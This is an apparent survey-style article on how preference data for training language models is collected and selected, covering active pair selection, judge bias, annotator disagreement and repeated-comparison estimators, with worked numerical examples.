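Melikidze and colleagues collected replies from 30 models other than the policy being trained. These models had 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, and each answered about 60,000 prompts. Twenty small networks scored every reply, and their disagreement gave each score an upper and a lower bound. A selector used the bounds to choose one pair per prompt, a large language model judged the pair, and the researchers trained the networks on the judgments before the next batch. At the end, they used the finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

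They proposed two selectors, both of which look for a large gap in quality:

- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible gap, meaning the upper bound of one reply minus the lower bound of the other.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each reply from between its bounds and takes the highest. It then draws a fresh set of scores and takes the lowest.

Suppose five replies to a prompt have scores of 3 ± 0.2 (A), 2.8 ± 0.3 (B), 0 ± 1.5 (C), 0 ± 1.5 (D) and −2 ± 0.2 (E). The table shows which pair each selector would pick and the selector's results in the experiment. Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model.

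| Selector | Pair in the example | Replies judged per prompt | Trained model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four random replies, with one of the other three | Varies | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| InfoMax: most uncertain outcome | C and D | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling: two likely best | A and B | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
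| MaxMinLCB: safest choice and its closest rival | A and B | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DeltaUCB | A and E | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | A or B, with E | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin: judge everything, take best and worst | A and E | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen: always one large and one small Qwen model | Fixed in advance | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting pairs for the most uncertain outcome, or for the two best replies, produced a worse model than selecting pairs at random. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better model than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match the full dataset without active selection.

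More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where a machine judge compares the model's replies with reference replies. DRTS led by 3 points on grade-school mathematics and by 2 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. DeltaUCB was slightly behind random pairs on IFEval. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated DRTS with five random seeds, its average gain on IFEval was 2.5 points, compared with 2.8 for the single random-pair run.

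The labels may have contributed little to these gains. In the example, the gap between A and E is 5, so under the Bradley-Terry model the judge would pick A more than 99% of the time. The answer would provide almost no information, but the policy can still learn from the contrast between a good reply and a bad one. DeltaQwen uses no labels and assumes that the large model's reply is better, yet the model trained on its pairs had the highest average. A reward model trained on the same pairs performed poorly, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety.

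### The pool, the training method and the yardstick

Both teams' rules favour large gaps, so that preference can't explain why only one team beat random selection. One difference is that Oh and colleagues' rule measures the gap by the policy's own margin, which reflects how far training has moved the policy, while the ActiveUltraFeedback selectors use scores from a separate model trained to predict quality.

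The supply of replies probably matters more. On the judge's five-point scale, the two replies in a random pair differed by about 1.0 on average, and those in a DRTS pair by 2.8. A selector can find gaps that wide only if the pool contains some bad replies. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, DRTS's gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. With the five largest and five smallest, it was 9.0. Replies from a single policy are likely to be even more alike than those from 15 large models. Oh and colleagues also suggest that such a pool is already so relevant to the policy that training on random pairs works well.

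A varied pool has its own price. The selection loop in ActiveUltraFeedback took about 32 GPU-hours, but generating the replies took 600.

The training method also affects the result. Under SimPO, a variant of DPO, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1, a difference about as large as the usual variation between runs. Under IPO, another variant, random pairs gained 12.3 points and DRTS 15.8. With InfoMax under IPO, the model's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 76% to almost zero.

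Selecting pairs for uncertainty can work better than random selection when the goal is an accurate reward model. Cercola and colleagues had a small policy generate replies and compared random pairs with pairs chosen for high scores, high uncertainty or a mixture of the two. With 1,400 labels, the reward model trained on the best mixture predicted a machine annotator's choices 59.7% of the time, against 56.1% for random pairs. With 3,500 labels, in a single run, choosing purely for high scores did best, at 63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs. The researchers didn't test whether the better reward model led to a better policy.

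### Choosing prompts before anyone labels them

ActiveUltraFeedback labels one pair for every prompt and selects only the replies. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select the prompts. For each one, the policy generates several replies, a reward model scores them, and the method calculates the preference variance:

PVar(x) = average over pairs of [σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)) − ½]²

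If a user asks whether the model is an AI, the replies are all much alike and the variance is near zero. If a user asks how to hack a computer, the model might write three refusals and two dangerous answers. If the two groups' scores are very far apart, 12 of the 20 ordered pairs of replies contribute 0.25 each, and the variance is about 0.15, out of a maximum of 0.25.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times PVar^(1/3), so reducing the variance to an eighth halves this upper bound. The theorem gives no lower bound, so a high-variance prompt can still change the policy very little.

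Models trained on the half of the prompts with the highest variance scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on a random half in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.4 points after correcting for reply length. For Llama-3.1-8B on the UltraFeedback prompts, the win rates were 36.2% for the highest-variance half, 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the lowest-variance half.

In their most striking result, training on the top 10% of prompts reached 34.3%, while training on the full dataset reached 32.5%. But they didn't test a random tenth, which might also have come close, since the model trained on everything had peaked about two-thirds of the way through. Guo and colleagues describe these labels as human, whereas Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data with a machine judge.

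### Paid labels and free ones

Some methods pay for labels on a few difficult comparisons and let a model label the rest. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *COACT* on mathematics and physics questions, with 300 paid labels in each of four rounds. The model answers each question eight times. Its most common answer becomes the preferred reply and its rarest becomes the rejected one. Questions on which the eight answers disagree go to a paid judge, as do some confident answers to questions unlike those the model has already got right. The model trains on its own labels for the other confident answers and writes new practice questions.

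CoAct brought Llama3-8B to 43.6% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 34.6% for random selection and 39.4% for the best of three uncertainty rules. When the researchers removed the free labels and the new questions, leaving only CoAct's choice of comparisons, the score was 36.4%, so most of its lead over random selection came from the extra training data.

The three uncertainty rules offer a cleaner test because they differed from random selection only in which comparisons they chose. They helped Llama3-8B on mathematics, where it started at 24%. Qwen3-4B started at 88%, and all three rules finished within about one point of random selection. On the physics questions, where Qwen3-4B started at 36%, the best rule reached 52% and random selection reached 44%. Targeted selection seems to help more when the model has more left to learn. However, on harder competition mathematics, where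 Qwen3-4B started at 69%, random selection beat all three rules.

A label such as "uncertainty-based" can cover different selection rules. Xu and colleagues describe one of those rules as choosing pairs for which the model is unsure of the winner, while Oh and colleagues' version chooses pairs with the largest margin. Although both teams cite the same paper by Muldrew and colleagues, the failure of one version is weak evidence about the other.

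Singhal, Huang and Fayek (November 2026) reported in *AERO* that their method beat random pairs when the replies came from the policy itself, the setting in which Oh and colleagues had found no benefit. The method uses several reward models, each of which votes for the best of 20 replies to a prompt. If a share pⱼ of the votes goes to reply j, the disagreement is −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is 0 when all the models agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two replies. The prompts with the most disagreement get paid labels, and the reward models label the rest.

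With equal numbers of labels from a reward model, up to 30,000, AERO's policies had higher win rates than those trained with ordinary online DPO and two other active methods. The comparison with ordinary online DPO again combines the effects of selection and extra training data, because AERO also trained on labels that didn't count toward this total. The same reward model also determined the win rates.

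To avoid training on ambiguous pairs, AERO discards most comparisons in which each reply's predicted probability of winning is roughly between 0.29 and 0.71. But a pair can also have a probability near one half because users disagree about which reply is better, and a developer deciding whether to personalise would want to ask about those pairs.

### When the judge has its own preferences

Machine judges supplied the labels in almost all of these experiments. The judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people on 62.7% of a set of AlpacaEval comparisons. Selection can make a judge's bias worse, because the bias may be strongest on the chosen pairs.

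Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, build the bias into the choice of questions. Suppose a judge likes long replies, and the warmer reply in most pairs is also the longer one. A vote for it could reflect either warmth or length. Their method measures the information about human preferences that remains after estimating the judge's bias:

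I_eff = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

A is the information about human preferences if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C is the overlap between them. For example, with one preference and one kind of bias, if A = D = 10 and C = 8, only 10 − 64/10 = 3.6 units of information about the preference remain. The method chooses comparisons to minimise ½ tr(G I_eff⁻¹), where G weights errors by how much they would change the policy's replies. This is a decision-weighted design applied to the whole policy instead of a single decision.

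On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the method cut average policy regret by 29.1% relative to a design that ignored the overlap. Both designs used the same weights G, so the result supports correcting for bias but does not test the weights. The regret was also calculated with a formula for choosing among fixed replies, not measured on a newly trained model.

### An experiment with a decision in it

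Most other selection rules don't consider which decision the answers could change. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists earlier methods that select for high entropy, large gradients, varied prompts or uncertain reward estimates, all to train a better model or reward model. Neither the failure in *Random Is Hard to Beat* nor the success in ActiveUltraFeedback shows whether a developer would choose between two finished policies more accurately by asking about the differences that matter to that choice. IDRL came closer to testing this, but it used simulated robots and a simulated expert.

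The missing experiment could be modeled on work in medicine. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) addresses how to choose a limited number of comparisons for clinicians so that the resulting treatment policy is as accurate as possible for a given group of patients.

A chatbot developer could start with two finished policies and fix the payoff of deploying each before choosing any questions. People would label a large set of comparisons, perhaps 20,000, to establish which policy is better. The developer could then simulate question selection hundreds of times with small budgets, drawing on the same stored answers to test random selection, an uncertainty rule, a gap rule, a D-optimal design and a decision-targeted rule. In each run, the developer would choose a policy based on the selected answers. The developer would compare the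 methods by the payoff lost through wrong choices plus the cost of labels and computing.

Suppose the two policies give identical replies to 80% of prompts, and people prefer B's reply 60% of the time on the rest. Of 100 randomly chosen comparisons, only about 20 would be informative, and the developer would pick the wrong policy nearly one time in five. Using all 100 comparisons on prompts where the replies differ would reduce that to about one in fifty. If people preferred B 75% of the time, 20 informative labels would already give the right choice about 99% of the time, so careful selection would barely help. The experiment therefore needs to compare closely matched policies using few labels. It also has to weight the answers by how often each kind of prompt occurs in real use. Otherwise, a rule that selects mostly medical prompts will favor the policy that is better on those prompts,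 even if it is worse overall.

The developer could also compare the rules by training a new policy on each rule's labels. The gap rule might well produce the best policy and still do badly at choosing between A and B, because it favors pairs whose answers the developer can already predict.

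## What a single forced choice leaves unknown about disagreement

Suppose 1,000 annotators each choose once between a brief reply and a detailed one, and each reply gets 500 votes. A method such as AERO, which drops most near-ties, would probably discard this pair. But the same vote could come from three different populations. Each person's preference may change from one occasion to another, so that they would pick the brief reply about half the time. Half the people may firmly prefer brief replies and the other half detailed ones. Or nobody may have a preference, and everyone picked at random because the screen had no button for a tie.

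The developer's best response depends on why people disagree. If everyone wavers, the developer can denoise and use either reply, since neither has an advantage. If there are two firm camps, it makes sense to personalise. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask, either by collecting richer feedback or by having the model find out what the user wants before it commits to anything. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out how much forced choices reveal about these possibilities and which extra data would tell them apart.

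### Three quantities behind one vote

Their model gives each annotator a stable type z, which covers anything lasting about the person, such as values, tastes or a habitual reading of the instructions. On a given query, a person who is free to answer as they like prefers the first reply (+1), prefers the second (−1) or picks neither (0). The same person may answer differently on different occasions. Write a(z) for the chance that they pick neither, and m(z) for the chance of +1 minus the chance of −1. Someone who picks the first reply nine times in ten and the second reply otherwise has m = 0.8. Then

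μ = E[m(z)],  τ = Var[m(z)],  α = E[a(z)]

The aggregate preference, μ, is the average direction of preference, from −1 to +1. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance in stable preference, m, between people. It excludes each person's changes of mind, so if everyone has m = 0, τ is zero however often they contradict themselves. The non-binary share, α, is the share of answers in which people would choose neither reply if they could.

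On a forced-choice screen, the model assumes that anyone who would have picked neither flips a fair coin. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator picks the first reply is then

P(first reply) = (1 + μ)/2

Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. The vote does limit them, though:

α ≤ 1 − |μ|  and  τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

If a person picks neither reply with probability a(z), their lean m(z) towards one of the replies is at most 1 − a(z) in size. Averaging this bound over people gives the limit on α. Because m(z) is at most 1 in size, its square is also at most 1 − a(z), and averaging the squares gives the limit on τ.

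Saravanan and colleagues prove that every pair of values within these limits fits the vote perfectly. If 70% of annotators pick the first reply, μ is 0.4 and α could be anything from 0 to 0.6. If α is 0.2, two very different populations could produce this 70/30 vote. In one, every annotator picks the first reply 60% of the time, the second 20% and neither 20%, so τ is 0. In the other, 60% of annotators always want the first reply, 20% always want the second and 20% never have a preference, so τ is 0.64.

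### Why more votes don't help

The table shows the three populations behind the 50/50 vote, and what a developer would see with other kinds of data.

| Population | τ | α | Single forced choices | Same person asked twice | Abstention allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | Half change their answer | Nobody abstains |
| Two firm camps | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | Nobody changes | Nobody abstains |
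| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50/50 | Half change their answer | Everyone abstains |

With single forced choices, the data have the same distribution in all three populations, so any rule for choosing among denoising, personalising and asking will recommend a given action with the same probability in each. The three actions' probabilities add up to 1, so at least one action has a probability of a third or less. In the population where that action is the right one, the rule fails at least two-thirds of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove the two-population version, where the worst failure rate is at least one half. A million votes would estimate μ very precisely but would not lower these failure rates. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model doesn't help either, because a reward gap of zero fits all three populations equally well.

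The proof covers labels with no record of who gave them, as in the standard training format (x, y₁, y₂, Z). A developer who records who gave each label could check whether the people who chose the brief reply here also choose brief replies in other pairs. That might reveal a stable taste, but only if the developer assumes the pairs test the same taste.

Anonymous votes also don't show how much people care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, a 2025 paper, shows that nobody can learn the average reward across users from anonymous preferences when users differ. If 60% of users gain 1 point from the brief reply and 40% gain 5 points from the detailed one, the brief reply wins the vote, but the detailed one is better by an average of 1.4 points per user.

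### What repeats and abstentions add

A same-person repeat puts the same comparison to the same annotator again. Code the two answers Y₁ and Y₂ as +1 or −1, so that their product is +1 if the answers match and −1 if they differ. For a person with stable preference m, the product averages m², and across people

E[Y₁Y₂] = μ² + τ

Subtracting μ² leaves τ. The same result has a form that is easier to use. Two different people disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2, and one person contradicts themselves with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2, so

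disagreement between people − disagreement within a person = τ/2

If two people disagree 50% of the time and one person changes their answer 20% of the time, the gap is 0.3 and τ is 0.6.

The rate at which annotators contradict themselves means little by itself. If 90% of annotators pick the same reply, two randomly chosen annotators will disagree only 18% of the time. Annotators who also contradict themselves 18% of the time may look fairly consistent, but τ is zero because the two rates are equal.

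A τ of 0.6 can also describe different populations. People could form two equal camps whose members pick their favourite about 89% of the time, or 60% could have fixed views, evenly divided, while the other 40% answer at random. Personalising would help everyone somewhat in the first population, but only the 60% with fixed views in the second. Repeating the question also leaves α unknown, because the 40% who answer at random may be torn between the replies (α = 0) or have no preference (α = 0.4).

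Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items to detect answers with no opinion behind them. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Repeating a forced choice can show that an answer is unstable, but it can't distinguish someone who has no opinion from someone who is torn.

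If people can abstain, the share who pick neither reply estimates α, and the difference between the shares who pick each reply estimates μ. But abstentions only put an upper limit on τ, because a group of waverers and a group with two equal, firm camps would both split 50/50 with nobody abstaining. A developer needs both repeats and abstentions to learn all three quantities. If the repeated comparisons also allow abstention, the developer can find out whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether those people lean a different way when they do choose.

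*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small amount of data on ties and repeated judgements, in which both ties and changes of mind were common. Participants compared two chatbot replies to their own past queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Of 821 judgements, 148 (18%) were ties. Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same reply 51 times (68%). They were more consistent when they had first called a reply "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%). We can't calculate τ from these figures because no two people judged the same queries.

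### Choosing between the three actions

Saravanan and colleagues turn the estimates into a decision with two thresholds, t_α and t_τ:

1. If α is above t_α, ask.
2. If α is at or below t_α and τ is above t_τ, personalise.
3. If neither is above its threshold, denoise.

They check α first so that the developer gets better feedback before taking either of the other actions. In their experiment, both thresholds are 0.15.

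To see what that number means for personalising, suppose μ = 0 and τ = 0.15. If every user gets the same reply, it will match the user's choice half the time. A developer who knew each user's stable preference could raise this to between 58% and 69%. The lower figure applies if 15% of people have firm views and the rest answer at random, and the higher one if everyone leans moderately one way or the other. Whether that improvement is worth the expense depends on the product, and the rule doesn't account for payoffs. It can also give odd results, such as when α is 0.2 and τ is 0.7. Under the rule, the developer should then ask, although four answers in five express a preference and most of those preferences are stable. A developer who can put a value on each action would do better to compare expected payoffs directly.

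The developer needs no extra data if more than about 96% of annotators pick the same reply. In that case, τ can't exceed 0.15 and α can't exceed 0.08, so the rule leads to denoising. If the vote is less one-sided, at least two of the actions remain possible.

Saravanan and colleagues tested the rule on 360 simulated queries, 120 for each action.

| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
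| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The experiment used the same set of values for μ in all three groups, so the votes did not help identify the right action. Each query had 512 single labels, plus between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of labels with abstention allowed. With single labels alone, the best available rule was to denoise everything, which was right a third of the time. Adding repeat pairs identified the queries to personalise but not the ones to ask about, and adding labels with abstention allowed did the reverse. Only adding both reliably identified all three groups.

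A normal approximation based on their settings suggests that, with 64 repeat pairs and 64 abstention-enabled labels, the combined rule gets about 94% of queries right. Most of the errors occur on queries that the developer should denoise. About one in seven queries of this kind has an estimated τ above 0.15 by chance, which would lead the developer to personalise for camps that don't exist. The test was also favourable, because the simulated annotators followed the model exactly and no query was close to a threshold.

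### How many labels one query needs

Saravanan and colleagues also give sample sizes that guarantee the right action. Let Γ be the margin, the smallest distance between any true value of τ or α and its threshold. Let Q be the number of queries and δ the acceptable chance of getting any of them wrong. For each query, it is enough to have

- (32/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) repeat pairs,
- (128/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) single labels, and
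- (2/Γ²) ln(6Q/δ) abstention-enabled labels.

In the experiment, the margin is 0.13, the distance from 0.02 to 0.15. For one query and a 5% chance of error, the formulas give 9,065 repeat pairs, 36,260 single labels and 567 labels that allow abstention. Each repeat pair contains two answers, so the total is about 55,000 answers about a single pair of replies.

No developer would need that many. The number is so large because the guarantee has to hold for every possible population and because the proof uses loose bounds. The proof requires each estimate to be within half the margin of the truth, although anything less than the full margin would do, and this alone quadruples the sample sizes. It also assumes that an error in μ could cause an error twice as large in μ², but the effect is far smaller near μ = 0. If the true value is 0 and the estimate is 0.05, μ² is wrong by only 0.0025, while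 the proof allows for 0.1.

A normal approximation gives a more realistic figure. When μ and τ are near zero, the average of Y₁Y₂ over n repeat pairs has a standard error of about 1/√n. Setting two standard errors equal to the margin gives 2/√n = 0.13, or n ≈ 237. The same approach reduces the 567 abstention-enabled labels to about 50.

Even 237 people answering the same comparison twice is far more than most projects could arrange for each query, so developers will probably have to pool similar queries and estimate an average τ for the group. For example, they could give each query to two people and ask one of them twice. They could then estimate the average τ by taking how often the two people disagree across all the queries, subtracting how often the person asked twice changes their answer, and doubling the result. With votes near 50/50, about 470 queries and 1,400 total answers would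 give the same precision as 237 repeat pairs on one query.

The developer has to compare people within each query before averaging. Suppose everyone has the same stable preferences, but they favour the first reply strongly on half the queries (μ = 0.8) and the second reply just as strongly on the rest (μ = −0.8). The pooled vote is 50/50, and the repeats match 82% of the time. Treating the pool as one query would give a τ of 0.64, although the true value is zero for every query. Even a correct average can hide a lot of variation between queries. An average τ of 0.15 could mean that every query is mildly divisive, or that a quarter of the queries have a τ of 0.6 and the rest have a τ of zero.

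### Why annotators disagree in real datasets

To pool queries sensibly, a developer needs some idea of why people disagree about them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in two datasets, MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of replies, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, leaving out cases with only ties and slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each reply had at least one annotator who considered it significantly better.

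The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
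| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotator error, which is plausible for length and formatting. Their reading of the replies shows that people had an understandable reason to choose either one. But each annotator judged each pair only once, so the data can't show whether the preferences were stable. Someone who preferred the 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces might prefer the 53-word one a few days later.

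The threshold rule can also lead to the wrong decision when a prompt is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 was an instruction to act as a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. One reply described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt. If an annotator reads the request the same way every time, repeats would produce a high τ, and the rule would favour personalising. But a user who wants a working command prompt today may want an explanation tomorrow, so it would be better for the model to ask what they mean.

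Ordinary reward models can't replace this kind of data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small predicted gap between two replies indicated that annotators disagreed about them. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predict a spread of opinion for each reply did better, at 0.55 to 0.65. But they were trained on one answer per person, so even a perfect model of this kind would predict the same 50/50 vote whether each person was undecided or half firmly preferred one reply and half the other.

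On ambiguous prompts, a machine judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to replies that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to replies that asked for clarification. A developer who relies on such scores could conclude that the model should never ask, even when people would welcome the question.

A forced choice also hides whether people would accept the reply they didn't choose. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants rated three replies to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people rating each prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two replies were each accepted by at least two of the three people. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. So the result shows that people will often accept more than one reply, but not that they agree on which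 ones. Someone who accepts two replies may also still prefer one of them.

### When the estimates mislead

The formula for τ assumes that only a stable preference links a person's two answers. Memory can easily break this assumption. Suppose everyone wavers, but 30% of annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. People then contradict themselves 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.3, which is twice the threshold for personalising. If people's preferences really do change between sessions, τ will instead be too low as a measure of what they wanted on the day.

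Forced guesses may not be fair coin flips either. If people with no preference pick the first reply with probability λ, the average vote measures

μ + (2λ − 1)α

instead of μ. Suppose 40% of answers come from people with no preference, who pick the longer reply three times in four, while everyone else divides evenly. The longer reply then wins 60/40, although people with a real preference are equally divided. If the developer doesn't know λ, forced choices no longer identify even μ.

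Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give reasons to expect that guesses aren't random. People may be undecided because the options don't differ in any important way, or because two things they care about conflict. When two things conflict, they may always follow the same rule, such as putting safety before detail. In simulations where people resolved their indecision differently from how the learning method assumed, its accuracy fell substantially on some measures and slightly on others. Personal habits would also distort the estimate of τ. If half of the people with no preference always choose the longer reply and the other half always choose the shorter one, repeated forced choices can't distinguish them from two groups with firm preferences.

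A correct estimate of τ doesn't show that the developer should accommodate the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues say the disagreement could reflect different values or just different readings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three would give the same answers if asked again, but the developer should fix the instructions before building a personalised model. And if a third of annotators consistently preferred a reply that recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine, τ would be 0.89, but the developer should still give everyone the safe reply.

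## Repeated labels: the same person, more people or new items

A developer with money for one more label can ask the same annotator to repeat a comparison, ask another annotator to make it, or have someone compare replies to a prompt that nobody has labelled yet. Each option adds one row to the dataset but provides different information. A repeat by the same annotator shows how firmly that person holds a preference. A label from another annotator shows how other people feel about the same replies, and a new item (a prompt with its replies) shows whether the preference extends to other requests.

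Repeated labels from the same person let a developer estimate persistent disagreement, τ, as the previous section explained. They can also matter to a developer who doesn't plan to personalise and only wants to deploy the policy that is better for users on average.

### Winning the vote while lowering average utility

Suppose that switching from policy A to policy B would raise utility by 0.4 for 60% of users and lower it by 0.8 for the other 40%. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.8 = −0.08, so the developer should keep A. Now let people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with a slope of 5, so that someone for whom B is better by L picks it with probability σ(5L). If each person makes one comparison, then

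P(B wins) = 0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.536

B wins 53.6% of comparisons, however many people take part. The vote gives the wrong result because σ flattens out. Each person in the minority feels twice as strongly as each person in the majority but has only about a quarter more effect on the vote, because a minority member's chance of picking B is 48 points below one half and a majority member's is 38 points above it.

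As noted in the previous section, anonymous votes can't reveal average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) found the same for users who each make a single comparison. It measured the loss by distortion, a voting-theory term for how far the chosen option's average utility can fall below the best option's. Methods built on a single Bradley-Terry model can have severe distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a vote, had the best worst-case guarantee, but it would still pick B in the example above.

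DPO has a related problem when there are more than two replies. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data, DPO orders replies by their Borda count, which is how often a reply beats the other replies in the dataset. The paper gives an example with three equally large groups of users. The first group values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second group reverses these values, and the third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries are each worth 1.33 on average and medium ones only 1, but DPO favours medium summaries because they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative.

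The Borda count also depends on which replies the developer included. In another of their examples, raising one reply's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's order of the other two. More annotators would not help in either case, because the votes are already exact.

### How many repeats are enough

If the same person makes the same comparison several times, the share of times they pick B estimates how strongly they prefer it. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) worked out how many comparisons it takes to rank models by average utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat each combination of a user and a task as a separate context, and what is learned in one context need not apply to another. They assume that the slope β is known and that a person's repeated answers are independent. Δ is the smallest difference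 in average utility between any two models.

The obvious method converts each person's share of wins into a utility gap, limits the result to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over contexts. The limit introduces bias. If the true gap is 1, for example, chance errors in the answers can lower the estimate but can't raise it above 1. This bias shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of comparisons per context, and adding more people doesn't reduce it. In the worst case, the method needs on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons per context.

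Without the limit, someone who picks B every time gets an estimate of infinity. Aiyer and Shao avoid this with harmonic numbers. If B wins W of d comparisons, the estimate of the gap is

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H₀ = 0

With a slope of 5, three wins out of four give 0.17 and four out of four give 0.42. These numbers can be far off for any one person, but most of the error cancels when the developer averages over people. To see why, let p be a person's chance of picking B. The true gap is then an infinite series,

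L = (1/β) Σ_k [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k

and the expected value of the estimate is exactly the first d terms. What remains shrinks exponentially with d, so the number of comparisons needed grows only as log(1/Δ). Halving Δ adds a roughly fixed number of comparisons instead of quadrupling the total.

A third method also reaches this logarithmic rate. It keeps the limited estimates but replaces each of the d + 1 possible results with a value chosen so that the average is nearly correct whatever the true gap is.

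For the A/B example, the harmonic method gives these expected results:

| Comparisons per person | Expected estimate of the average change from switching to B |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.014 |
| 3 | +0.023 |
| 6 | +0.018 |
| 11 | +0.002 |
| 12 | −0.001 |
| 20 | −0.022 |
| Unlimited | −0.080 |

The estimate has the wrong sign until everyone has made the same comparison twelve times. The first few repeats make it slightly worse, because the majority's moderate preferences become clear sooner than the minority's strong ones.

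The logarithm also hides the effect of the slope. Aiyer and Shao's proof limits the bias to 0.01 to guarantee the right ranking when Δ is 0.08. Their formula then requires 12 comparisons per context if the slope is 1 and about 400 if it is 5. A steep slope means people with quite different strengths of preference all pick the same reply nearly every time, so it takes many answers to tell them apart.

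No other method can avoid the logarithm. With d answers per person, the data determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵈ. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations that share these averages but rank the models in opposite orders. Any method would give the wrong ranking at least half the time for one of these populations.

### Following a streak for a random time

Most people don't have to make all those comparisons, however. Aiyer and Shao's fourth method decides at random how many answers to use from each context, usually only a few. If the first k answers are all wins, the method adds 1/k, divided by the probability that the random number is at least k, to the estimate. If they are all losses, it subtracts the same amount.

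Suppose the method has a one-half chance of stopping after each comparison, and it draws three comparisons for someone who answers B, B and then A. The first win adds 1. The streak of two adds 1/2 divided by 1/2, which is another 1. The third answer breaks the streak and adds nothing. Dividing the total by the slope of 5 gives an estimate of 0.4. The few people with long sequences get more weight to make up for the sequences that ended early.

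With this method, the average number of comparisons per context stays constant as Δ shrinks, although the maximum still grows as log(1/Δ). The constant depends on the slope, for the same reason as before. The developer needs a rough idea of Δ to set the maximum. Without a maximum, the guarantees hold for the expected number of comparisons, but an occasional person may be asked to make a very long sequence of comparisons.

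When Aiyer and Shao reduced Δ from 0.06 to 0.002 in simulations with five models, the random method used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per context on average, while the number the obvious method needed rose steeply. They also built simulated users from 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, estimated each model's score in each group, and changed the mix of prompts without changing any model's average utility. The obvious method needed far more comparisons when the mix was unfavourable to it, while the number the other three methods needed hardly changed. All the simulated users followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the experiments don't show what happens when the slope is wrong or differs between people.

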